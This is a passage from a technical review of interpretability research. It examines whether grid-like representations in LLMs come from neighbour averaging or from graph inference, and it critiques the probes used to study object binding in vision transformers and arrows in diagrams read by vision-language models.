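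Removing the 32 induction heads more than halved accuracy but didn't destroy the grid, so having the grid in its activations isn't enough for the model to do the task. Removing the 32 previous-token heads destroyed the grid and also lowered accuracy. That drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model needs the grid, because induction heads depend on the output of previous-token heads. Arditi judged the grids by eye from plots. An NDCG score would have measured how much of each grid remained.

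Park and colleagues had considered copying and rejected it. A perfect copier needs to have met the current word only once before. If words arrived at random from a graph of n nodes, its accuracy after l words would be

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

For 16 nodes, the formula reaches 0.96 after 50 words, but Llama needed about 1,000 words to reach 0.90. On larger graphs, Llama's accuracy rose slowly and then more quickly, which didn't match the formula or a version of it that required two earlier sightings.

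This rules out a perfect copier but not a gradual one, since an induction circuit may need many repetitions before it outweighs the model's other predictions about the text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found that disabling induction heads in models of about 3 billion parameters did more harm at later positions in ordinary text, so these heads seem to contribute more as context builds up.

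### What averaging does to a grid

Previous-token heads could also create the grid. The word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours, and over a long walk each neighbour precedes it about equally often. Suppose a head simply adds the previous word's vector to the current one. Averaged over many occurrences, the vector for word i becomes

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (1/dᵢ) Σ eⱼ, summed over the neighbours j of i

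where eᵢ is the word's original vector and dᵢ is its number of neighbours. Arditi applied this step once to 16 random vectors with 4,096 entries each. Their first two principal components had shown no pattern before the step, but showed a clear grid after it.

The dot products explain why. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so we can treat them as exactly perpendicular, with length 1. If i and j are neighbours, ẽᵢ contains eⱼ with weight 1/dᵢ, and ẽⱼ contains eᵢ with weight 1/dⱼ. Neighbours on a grid have no neighbours in common, so nothing else contributes, and

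ẽᵢ·ẽⱼ = 1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ

If i and j aren't neighbours but have c neighbours in common, the dot product is c/(dᵢdⱼ). On the 4 × 4 grid, inner words have four neighbours, corner words have two, and the other words on the border have three:

| Pair | Path distance | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Corner and border | 1 | 0.83 |
| Border and border | 1 | 0.67 |
| Border and inner | 1 | 0.58 |
| Inner and inner | 1 | 0.50 |
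| Corner and the nearest inner word | 2 | 0.25 |
| Border words on either side of a corner | 2 | 0.22 |
| All other pairs two steps apart | 2 | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| All remaining pairs | 3 to 6 | 0 |

Every pair of neighbours scores at least 0.50 and every other pair at most 0.25, so each word's neighbours rank first and the NDCG is 1. Cosine and distance also give perfect rankings, and the normalized energy falls from 0.20 to 0.11. A single round of averaging over pairs that occur in the text produces all of these results without inferring anything about the graph. A perfect score on a raw comparison is therefore no evidence that the model has inferred the grid.

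Averaging also explains the plots. Like Node2Vec training, it favours the graph's slowly changing eigenvectors over alternating ones, so the slow ones have the most variance and dominate the plots. In this idealised case, the first two components hold a little over a third of the variance, and a plot of them omits the rest.

Park and colleagues proved that when vectors have the lowest Dirichlet energy possible without collapsing, their leading components are the same slow patterns. In Llama, the first two components matched these patterns with cosines of about 0.95 for the grid and 0.75 for the hexagonal graph. Park and colleagues offered this as support for their hypothesis that the model does something like energy minimization. But one round of averaging produces much the same patterns, so the match is consistent with both explanations.

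The weekday result also fits. Suppose the new ring joins each day to the days two places away in the calendar. Averaging then multiplies the calendar ring's coordinates by 1 + cos(102.9°) = 0.78 and the new ring's by 1 + cos(51.4°) = 1.62. The calendar ring will stay in the first two components if it starts more than about 2.1 times as large as the new one, which is plausible because calendar order appears constantly in training data.

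A single round of averaging differs from a full map of the grid at longer distances. Words at opposite corners are six steps apart, but their dot product is 0, the same as for words three steps apart. A rank correlation using only pairs at least three steps apart would detect this. It still couldn't, in general, distinguish averaging from inference, because each further round of averaging produces nonzero dot products between words farther apart.

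### Why the grid appears late

Arditi lists several gaps in this explanation. A real attention head transforms the previous word's vector before adding it, and its matrices have too low a rank to pass on an exact copy. The network also has many heads and layers, and the post covers only the 4 × 4 grid. The timing is harder to explain, because previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt but the grid becomes clear only after many words. Having too few occurrences to average over can't fully explain the delay, because Park and colleagues' window stays at 50 words however long the prompt gets.

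Arditi suggests that a theory by Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, may give a fuller account. The theory assumes, without explaining why, that each word attends to earlier occurrences of certain other words, such as its neighbours, roughly in proportion to how often they have appeared. Under this assumption, a word's vectors at different positions converge on a single vector as the prompt grows, with a gap at position k of at most a constant divided by √k. Each layer then averages these vectors over the graph again, so more layers make them smoother.

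Yang and colleagues report that their assumption accounts for more than 70 per cent of the attention connections in real models, but their main proof leaves out the step in which each layer adds its output to the vector it received. The attention they assume is a generalised form of what induction heads do, but Arditi's grid still appeared without the 32 strongest induction heads. If the theory is right about Llama, other heads must be doing much of the averaging.

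### Does the layout affect the next word?

The model may use the grid even if it arose as a by-product. Park and colleagues tested this by changing the current word's first two principal components to match those of a different word. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent without an edit and 16 per cent with a random edit. Changing three components raised the figure to 68 per cent. The researchers describe the causal link as strong but incomplete.

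The edit may have worked without the model reading positions from a map. The components that separate the 16 words also help identify them, so changing "apple" to resemble "sand" in those components could make an induction head attend to the words that followed "sand", which would produce the same result.

*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) removed the layout instead of editing it. The main components from ten walks on the same grid lay mostly in one three-dimensional subspace. Deleting that subspace cut accuracy from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while deleting a random three-dimensional subspace left it at 89.7 per cent. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 28 per cent, and removing the subspace as well reduced it to 20 per cent, close to the 18.8 per cent expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant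 part of how these heads help the model predict neighbours.

The control in this experiment is weak. It deletes three random directions out of 4,096, which contain on average less than 0.1 per cent of a vector's squared length, so the deletion changes almost nothing. Deleting three other directions with as much variance as the tested subspace would be a fairer comparison. The tested subspace also helps to distinguish the words, so deleting it could disrupt copying.

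Another of Ransome's results supports the averaging account. Different walks produced similar subspaces when the same words stayed in the same places on the grid, but the subspaces barely overlapped when those words were rearranged. We would expect this if each word's vector contained a mixture of its neighbours' vectors, because rearranging the grid changes which vectors go into the mixture.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that both mechanisms are at work. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that switched between walks on a grid and a ring every 100 words. When the graphs shared 16 words and each supplied half of the segments, both layouts were visible in separate principal components. They argue that copying would have blended the graphs into one. However, principal components are always perpendicular, so finding the graphs in perpendicular subspaces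 adds little evidence by itself. Applying Arditi's averaging step to the same mixed prompts would show whether averaging blends the graphs or keeps both visible.

They also found that the model needed more context to learn the grid than the ring, which they interpret as a bias towards simpler graphs. But a random walk on a ring keeps returning to the same few words, so a model that only copied from the prompt would also learn the ring sooner. Their energy measurements don't clearly support inference either. In the ring experiment, the normalized energy should have fallen as the prompt grew, but it rose from 0.785 to 0.828, a change smaller than the reported spread of 0.076. Both values are still below the score of about 1.07 that unrelated vectors on a 16-node ring would get, because the energy is normalized by each node's number of neighbours.

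Two interventions provide more direct evidence. In the first, Kowalyshyn and colleagues replaced the final activation in a ring prompt with one from a grid prompt that ended in the same word. At layer 30, this transferred 99 per cent of the preference for grid neighbours over ring neighbours, including neighbours whose edge had never appeared in the ring prompt. However, layer 30 is the second-to-last layer (numbering starts at 0), so the activation already contains most of the model's prediction. The grid prompt was 1,400 words long and would have crossed each edge dozens of times, so the transferred prediction could have come from copying.

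In the second intervention, they subtracted the average activation for ring prompts from the average for grid prompts and added five times the difference to new ring prompts. This recovered 45 per cent of the preference for grid neighbours. A random vector of the same length recovered 2 per cent, and a vector computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. A single direction therefore shifts predictions from ring towards grid in many different prompts, which is hard to explain if the model only looks up individual pairs. Some of the effect might come from word frequency, because a walk on the grid visits inner words more often than corner words, while a walk on a ring visits every word equally often. The vector also had much less effect on edges missing from the prompt, so specific pairs still seem to matter.

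### Predictions that copying can't make

A model can solve the original task by copying alone, so the task can't fully distinguish copying from inference. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), each node of a hidden 4 × 4 grid stood for four words, and each visit to a node during the walk added one of its four words, chosen at random, to the prompt. The researchers kept some pairs of words out of the long prompt, even though their nodes were neighbours, then tested whether the model would predict one word after the other. They report that it did, and conclude that it had learned the hidden graph.

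One round of averaging couldn't produce this result. The two words have never been next to each other, and neighbouring nodes on a grid have no neighbours in common, so the dot product of their averaged vectors is 0. A second round would connect them through other words for the same nodes. The model must therefore combine several pairs, but repeated averaging might be one way of doing so. In that case, averaging would produce a layout that is also useful for predicting pairs that never appeared in the prompt.

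In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found that models make little use of the layout when the task changes. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, and the vectors in all four came to reflect the graph. The models predicted valid next words when they continued the walk directly. They did poorly when the walk was in the user's message and the answer came in a separate reply, although the energy and the correlation between vector distance and grid distance were about the same. Copying could explain the difference, since an induction head searches for earlier occurrences of the current token, and at the start of a reply that token is a formatting marker rather than the last word of the walk.

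In a harder task, the prompt gave examples of a rule after the walk, such as pairing each word with the one two rows below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The best accuracy was about 40 per cent, on the 4 × 4 grid. Some models exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle. The models' representations of the same words also reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues therefore call the representations largely "inert". They also tested reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did better when the words lay along a line but poorly on grids.

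Solved examples in the prompt can help a model use the layout. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 solved examples of the whole task before the question. Each example had its own walk, with the words in new places, so the model couldn't copy the answer from an earlier grid. With these examples, all three Qwen3 models became more accurate at finding the word two steps to the right on all five types of grid.

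The layout itself hardly improved as the researchers added examples. They trained a two-dimensional distance probe to predict which words were neighbours, and neither its AUC nor the normalized energy changed much. Their baseline was unrelated random vectors, which had an AUC of about 0.5. Averaged random vectors would be a stricter baseline, because the distances derived above imply an AUC of roughly 0.65 on the 4 × 4 grid even with an untrained two-dimensional map.

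To measure how much the models relied on the layout, Matsutani and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe and deleted the directions it found. They compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions, matching the size of the change to each vector. Deleting the layout's directions did more damage, and the gap was wider when the prompt included solved examples. Models can therefore rely on the layout to different degrees even when the probe score is the same.

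The examples also changed which directions encoded the layout. Probes trained on prompts with solved examples failed on prompts without them, so a researcher who looked only along fixed directions could wrongly conclude that the graph had disappeared. Matsutani and colleagues caution that greater use of the layout explains only part of the improvement, because the examples can also teach shortcuts such as ruling out candidate answers.

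## Relations between image patches, objects and diagram nodes

Images have no agreed tree or graph, whereas most linguists accept that a sentence has a tree, even if they disagree about its details. A photograph of a man on a horse could be described as two objects, a hierarchy of parts such as heads and legs, or a network of relations such as "rides", and the picture alone doesn't determine which description is right. Researchers have instead used hand-drawn outlines of objects, trees taken from captions, and artificial diagrams made from a known graph.

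### Object outlines as a graph

In image collections such as ADE20K and COCO, annotators have outlined the objects in each photograph. To get a graph, a researcher lays the patch grid over the outlines and joins every two patches that belong to the same object. Each object becomes a separate group of patches that are all joined to one another. Any two patches are either one edge apart or not connected, so a distance probe has no path lengths greater than one to match and only has to predict whether the two patches belong to the same object.

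Even this simple graph depends on how patches are assigned to objects and how finely the objects are annotated. A patch on the edge of an object also covers part of something else. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, assigned each patch by majority vote among its pixels. Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, used a patch only if one object filled at least 60 per cent of it. A patch on a mug's handle and a patch on its side are neighbours in the graph if the annotators outlined the mug as a whole, but they could count as parts of different objects if the handle was outlined separately.

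### Do two patches belong to one object?

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes on ADE20K to predict whether two patches share an object. Their main probe is bilinear:

p = σ(xᵀWy + b)

Here x and y are the activations for the two patches, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the score into a probability. W is symmetric because the relation has no direction. Most experiments used DINOv2-Large, which has 24 layers. The model divided each image into a grid of 37 × 37 patches. In each pass through the data, the researchers trained the probe on the pairs among 64 randomly chosen patches per image.

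They also tried a linear probe, which gives each patch a score f and adds the scores of the two patches. Such a probe can't solve the task in general. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are on one object and b₁ and b₂ are on another. The two same-object pairs have a total score of f(a₁) + f(a₂) + f(b₁) + f(b₂). The cross-object pairs (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) have the same total, so a linear probe, unlike a bilinear one, can't score both same-object pairs above both cross-object pairs.

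The bilinear probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onward, reaching 90.2 per cent at layer 18. It beat a version with a diagonal W, which can only weight the model's own dimensions. The information therefore seems to be spread across combinations of dimensions. The bilinear probe also beat probes that first assigned each patch to a class or an object and then compared the assignments.

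### What 90 per cent accuracy can hide

Most pairs of patches in a photograph are on different objects. In this test, a probe that labelled every pair "different" would be right for 72.6 per cent of pairs and wrong for the other 27.4 per cent. The bilinear probe was wrong for 9.8 per cent, which is about 64 per cent fewer errors. Accuracy doesn't show how those errors were split between same-object and different-object pairs. If they were all same-object pairs, the probe would have missed 36 per cent of the pairs that share an object.

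NDCG over a full list would also be hard to interpret here, because a random order scores about 0.77 if 27.4 per cent of the other 1,368 patches are on the same object as the query patch. Singal instead trained probes on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs and reported AUC as the summary score. Random guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5 whatever the proportion of same-object pairs.

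Li and colleagues compared their probe with several simpler rules. A threshold on the distance between the two patches' vectors classified 77.2 per cent of pairs correctly. Cosine, the dot product and a score built from the next layer's attention matrices also did worse than the trained probe. These last three results are hard to trust because the printed formulas have a minus sign in front of the similarity, which would give more similar patches a lower probability of sharing an object. If the researchers used the formulas as printed, the low scores are weak evidence about whether raw similarity works.

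Another weakness of the attention baseline is that it multiplies the layer's complete query and key matrices, which adds up the scores of all the heads. If only a few heads distinguish between objects, the scores of the other heads could obscure that distinction.

### Differences between models

The probe's best accuracy depended on how the model had been trained. It was between 86.7 and 90.2 per cent for four sizes of DINOv2, 84.2 per cent for a model trained to classify images, and 82.9 per cent for CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. For MAE, which is trained to fill in hidden patches, it was 76.3 per cent, 3.7 points above the accuracy of always answering "different". Li and colleagues conclude that the signal comes from certain kinds of training, not from the architecture alone. Probing an untrained network would have tested more directly whether the architecture alone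 is enough.

The comparison with DINOv2 may also be unfair. DINOv2 processed each image whole, but the researchers cut the enlarged image into smaller crops for the models that take smaller inputs. CLIP, for instance, processed only 16 × 16 patches at a time. If the two patches in a pair fell in different crops, attention couldn't have linked them. This might lower the scores of CLIP, MAE and the classifier relative to DINOv2, although it doesn't explain why MAE did worse than the other two.

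### Identical objects

Two objects of the same kind are harder to tell apart than two different ones. To test this, Li and colleagues made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches by surface appearance. By the middle layers, it increasingly grouped them by individual object. In the later layers, it treated all the red cars as one object.

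At the start, the identical cars differ only in position. If two patches look the same and have the same position vector, they enter the network as the same vector, produce the same query, and receive the same mix from attention, so they stay identical at every layer. The researchers trained another probe to predict each patch's coordinates and found that its error rose sharply at layer 21. They suggest that the network discards exact positions once it no longer needs them, and that this also removes the difference between the cars.

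They also subtracted the vectors of matching patches on identical cars and found that the differences clustered by pair of cars. They interpreted this as a low-dimensional label for each object. But matching patches on a given pair of cars are always the same distance and direction apart, so a smooth code for position would produce similar clusters. Both results come from a few constructed images.

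### Scrambling the signal

To test whether DINOv2 uses the signal, Li and colleagues took the part of each vector that the probe reads at layer 18 and shuffled it between patches. They then retrained simple classifiers to outline objects and measured the overlap between the predicted and true regions, as a share of their combined area. Shuffling lowered this score from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent for individual objects and from 44.1 to 39.2 per cent for object classes. It also raised DINOv2's training loss from 0.618 to 0.675.

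In the opposite test, they used the true outlines to give every patch its object's average signal. The score for individual objects rose only to 37.0 per cent, even though this edit puts the correct answer into the vectors.

These results are weak evidence that the model relies on the same-object relation in particular, because the study didn't test whether shuffling an equally large but unrelated part of the vectors would do as much harm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link between the signal and performance on other tasks. Attention weights correlated only weakly with the probe's scores in the middle layers, at 0.16 and 0.20 in the two layers they highlight.

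### Patches that are far apart

Patches on the same object are usually close together, so a probe could score well by linking whatever is nearby. Singal looked only at pairs that share an object and measured how the probe's probability of "same object" changed with the distance between the patches. The table gives the results at layer 6 of DINOv3-Large, a newer version of DINOv2, for objects of different sizes. Sizes and distances are in patches:

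| Distance between the patches | Objects of 8–16 | Objects of 32–64 | Objects of 64 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3–6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6–10 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10–15 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 15–22 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 22–32 | – | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The columns are nearly the same, so the probability depends mainly on distance and hardly on size. This explains why the probe's accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5 per cent for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6 per cent for the largest objects, which contain more pairs of patches that are far apart. The control for size is less convincing at long range, because an object of 16 patches can contain two patches that are 15 apart only if it is very thin or in separate pieces.

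Singal fitted the decline with the formula

P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance, λ sets how quickly the first term fades, and c is a floor. On COCO, λ was about 5.5 patches for DINOv3, so the first term halved roughly every four patches, and c was 0.43. CLIP gave similar values. MAE's AUC was only 0.54, which left nothing to fade, though Singal tested just one layer of it.

Singal considers the decline close to expected, since nearby patches have similar vectors, and gives more weight to the floor of 0.43. But the floor is hard to interpret without a comparison. Half the training pairs were from the same object, so a probe with no information would give 0.5. At 0.43, the probe leans towards classifying distant patches of one object as belonging to different objects. Showing that some signal remains at long range would require the probabilities for patches on different objects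 at the same distance, or an AUC for each distance.

The probe's training may also have produced part of the decline. Nearby patches are more likely to belong to the same object, so a probe that can detect the distance between patches should give distant pairs a lower probability. Syntax probes may have learned their bias towards nearby words in the same way. Singal found the decline with three kinds of probe and concluded that it is a property of the model's vectors, but all three were trained on pairs with the same imbalance. The decline ranged from 0.19 for the bilinear probe to 0.44 for a small network. Training on pairs matched for distance would show how much of it remains.

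The same problem affects Singal's result for objects of one class. When two patches were on different objects, the probe was about 13 points less accurate if the objects belonged to the same class. The gap stayed about as large after matching pairs on distance or size. With a threshold on raw cosine, the gap was only 5 or 6 points, which Singal takes as a sign that the model's signal for objects partly follows class. But patches from different classes are always on different objects, so any probe trained on mixed pairs will learn to use class, whereas raw cosine involves no training.

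The probe grouped a part, such as a handle, with the rest of its object as readily as it grouped any two patches of that object. We would expect this, since the outlines used in training included the parts. When Singal compared objects of equal size, partly hidden objects scored almost the same as fully visible ones. Without matching for size, the partly hidden objects scored 8 to 10 points higher.

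### The model's own comparisons

A trained probe can learn shortcuts from its labels. Instead of training one, Sabri and colleagues used the comparisons that attention heads already make between patches, with matrices learned during the network's own training. They tested eight mid-sized ("Base") vision transformers and scored each pair of patches by the cosine between their queries, keys, values or full activations, by the query–key dot product, and by the attention weight.

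They also made the test harder. Both patches in a pair were on objects of the same category in the same image, and they matched every same-object pair with a different-object pair at exactly the same offset. For example, if two patches on one zebra were three rows and one column apart, the test also included two patches on different zebras with that offset. Before this matching, distance between patches alone gave an AUC of 0.79 on COCO; afterwards, it was no better than chance.

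The researchers did use labels to choose the best layer and head for each model, on 102 images from another collection, Pascal VOC. They then kept those choices fixed for 1,414 COCO images. The table compares their AUCs with the accuracy of Li and colleagues' probe on larger models with the same kinds of training:

| Model | Li and colleagues' probe, accuracy (%) | Cosine of activations, AUC | Query–key product, AUC | Attention weight, AUC |
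|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2 | 0.565 | 0.690 | 0.738 |
| Image classifier | 84.2 | 0.594 | 0.609 | 0.625 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 0.611 | 0.728 | 0.746 |
| MAE | 76.3 | 0.610 | 0.742 | 0.765 |

MAE scored lowest with the trained probe but highest by attention weight, so its low probe score doesn't show that it fails to distinguish objects. The form of the probe can't be the main reason for the low score either. Apart from some rescaling, a head's query–key product is a bilinear score, so the trained probe could have learned it.

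The pairs used in training are a more likely cause. In most of them, the two patches differ in category or are far apart, so a probe can lower its error most by learning to use category and distance. MAE's vectors may hold less information about category. The crops, the larger models and the use of plain accuracy could also contribute. Training the bilinear probe on Sabri and colleagues' matched pairs would help separate these explanations.

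### Where patches look

Sabri and colleagues found that two patches on one object often attend to the same region, even if they don't attend to each other. They summarise this with an attention address, which is the average position a patch attends to:

μᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the row and column of patch j, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of patch i's attention that goes to patch j. A patch that gives 75 per cent of its attention to position (2, 3) and 25 per cent to (2, 7) has the address (2, 4).

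In the chosen DINOv2 head, the distance between two addresses separated objects with an AUC of 0.807 on COCO. The addresses worked even when every pair combined body parts that look different, such as a head and a torso. The AUC for telling whether the two parts belonged to the same person was 0.935, compared with 0.651 for the cosine of full activations. On the Pascal VOC images, replacing the head's attention with a map that simply favoured nearby patches reduced the AUC from 0.870 to 0.518.

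The researchers then pasted two identical zebras onto a background. In layer 10 of 12, the two copies had separate addresses. When the researchers moved one copy, its address shifted by an average of 4.7 patches, while the other's shifted by 1.0. This seems to conflict with the finding that the red cars merged in the later layers of DINOv2-Large, but a vector can mostly encode what an object is while one head still picks out where it is. The two studies also used models of different sizes.

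To explain the addresses, the researchers averaged the head's keys at each grid position over many images. A quadratic function of row and column explained 91 per cent of the variation in these averages. A query's dot products with the function's five non-constant terms therefore give five numbers that describe where the patch would attend if the keys contained only position. In an untrained network, the same five numbers barely separated objects (AUC 0.537 on COCO).

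They tested this account by changing the query of a patch on person A as little as possible so that the five numbers matched those of a patch on person B. They then measured the patch's attention to B minus its attention to A. The edit raised this difference from −0.50 to +0.22, while edits of equal size that did not change the five numbers barely affected it (−0.49). This is better evidence of use than the shuffling test, because the edit had a predicted effect and a matched control.

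However, the effect was mostly local. In later heads that also distinguish individuals, the patch still favoured person A. The researchers didn't test whether the edit changed the whole model's output.

### Trees borrowed from captions

*Finding Structural Knowledge in Multimodal-BERT* (Milewski, de Lhoneux and Moens, 2022) used the grammatical structure of a photograph's caption to build a "scene tree" of the objects in the picture. The images came from Flickr30k, in which annotators had linked phrases in the captions to regions of the image. An automatic parser produced a dependency tree for each caption. The whole image became the root of the scene tree, and each region was attached to the region whose phrase was the nearest above its own in the caption's tree.

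For the caption "A man in a hat rides a horse", the hat attaches to the man, and the man and the horse both attach to the image. The path distance is 1 from the man to the hat and 2 from the man to the horse.

Milewski and colleagues trained Hewitt and Manning's distance and depth probes on UNITER and ViLBERT, two models that process captions and image regions together. Their baseline was the region vectors that the models receive as input from an object detector. The distance probe's scores fell steadily from layer to layer and ended far below this baseline. The depth probe did slightly better than the baseline, but not consistently. The researchers conclude that the models do not encode scene trees.

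A weak probe is unlikely to fully explain the falling scores, because the same probe did fairly well on the detector's vectors and changing its rank made little difference. But the result on the detector's vectors also suggests that the probe wasn't measuring relations. The detector describes each region mainly by what is inside it, so the probe could have learned general facts, such as that hats tend to attach to people. The scores may therefore fall because each object's identity becomes harder to read with a linear map, rather than because the models lose relations between objects.

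The biggest problem is that the scene tree depends on how the caption is worded. Someone else might describe the same photograph as "A horse with a man on its back stands in a field". The man would then attach to the horse, and the distance between them would be 1 instead of 2. Most images in Flickr30k have five captions and so can have five different trees. If the region vectors depend mostly on the image, comparing those trees would show how well any probe could do.

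Copying the caption's structure into the region vectors would also be of little use to the models, because the word vectors already contain it. On the same captions, the probes recovered grammatical trees from the models' word vectors about as well as from BERT's, and hiding the image made almost no difference. The study therefore shows that region vectors don't follow trees built from captions, but it doesn't rule out some other structure, such as one based on which objects touch or support each other.

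### Arrows in diagrams

Researchers can be sure of the ground truth for artificial diagrams because they draw each one from a known graph. In *Nodes Are Early, Edges Are Late*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) generated diagrams of five nodes joined by solid or dashed arrows. Each node had a letter, a shape and a colour. They studied models that answer questions about images, mainly Qwen3-VL-8B. In these models, a vision encoder turns the image into patch vectors, which a language model receives along with the question.

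The researchers trained linear classifiers at every layer to answer questions such as "What colour is node A?" or "What is the direction of the edge between A and B?" from a single vector. An early probe could reach 100 per cent accuracy on a patch by decoding whatever colour was there, regardless of whether the node was A. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams that lacked the node or edge in question, where the correct answer was "not applicable".

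In the vision encoder, the probes could read a node's colour and shape from patches near it, and totals, such as the number of edges, from patches almost everywhere, including the blank background. Accuracy on edges stayed close to the threshold for chance in the vision encoder, but rose sharply in the language model at the words of the question that named the nodes. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that edges become linearly readable only in the language model's text tokens. Yoshida (2024) had reported that two older models, CLIP and BLIP, don't encode edge direction in a low-dimensional subspace.

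Qwen3-VL's answers about whether an edge existed were correct in 69.6 per cent of cases, when guessing would give 50. The language model receives the picture only through the vision encoder's vectors, so those vectors must contain the information in some form. The same argument applies to edge direction. The question was worded identically for every diagram, so any difference that the probes could read at its tokens must have come from the image.

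The probe is therefore the more likely problem. An edge is a relation between two nodes, but each classifier received only one vector. One could instead compare the patches at A and B using a bilinear probe with a non-symmetric W. Until someone tries this, the result shows only that the edge isn't linearly encoded in any single patch.

The scoring also made success harder, because the extra answer, "not applicable", counted as wrong whenever the edge was present. A probe that gave this answer half the time and was right in 90 per cent of the other cases would score 45 per cent on direction, below the threshold of 50, even though its answers clearly contain information about direction.

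"Not linearly separable" is too strong for some properties of edges. The researchers replaced every patch vector from which a probe could beat the threshold with the average of the remaining patches in that image, then asked the model the same questions. The table gives its accuracy, with replacement of an equal number of random patches as the control:

| Question | Chance (%) | No change (%) | Readable patches replaced (%) | Random patches replaced (%) |
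|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a node | 12.5 | 91.4 | 11.7 | 83.4 |
| Colour of an edge | 12.5 | 57.3 | 32.1 | 53.8 |
| Whether an edge exists | 50.0 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 68.6 |
| Direction of an edge | 50.0 | 49.3 | 48.8 | 50.3 |

Some patches evidently held the colour of an edge in a readable form, and the model used them. Replacing the patches from which the existence of an edge could be read, which made up only 3.5 per cent of all patches, did not harm the model's performance. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on information stored non-linearly. The information could equally be spread over several patches, each containing little of it.

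The direction result is a clear case of a model not using information that a probe can decode. The probes recovered the direction from the text tokens all the way to the final layer, but the model's answers were no better than chance.

A later version of the paper limits the claim further. In repeat tests on flowcharts with text labels, the probes could read every property of the edges from single patches in the vision encoder. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the labels, the higher resolution or the more varied layouts may explain this result. The probes may also have detected the layout rather than the arrows. The drawing software positions boxes according to the arrows between them, so reversing an arrow could move the boxes. This is harder to rule out because the evaluation used a single base flowchart for the edge questions.

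If vision encoders represent arrows poorly, the cause may be their training. Yoshida and colleagues searched the text used to train an older model, LLaVA-1.5, and found that only 0.03 per cent of the examples in one stage and 0.10 per cent in another described the direction of an arrow. In *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?*, Terashita, Tozaki and colleagues (2025) trained an image encoder on artificial diagrams whose edges could not be inferred from the text or the positions of the nodes. They tested it with probing, image retrieval and captioning, and concluded that removing these clues helps a model learn to recognise edges.
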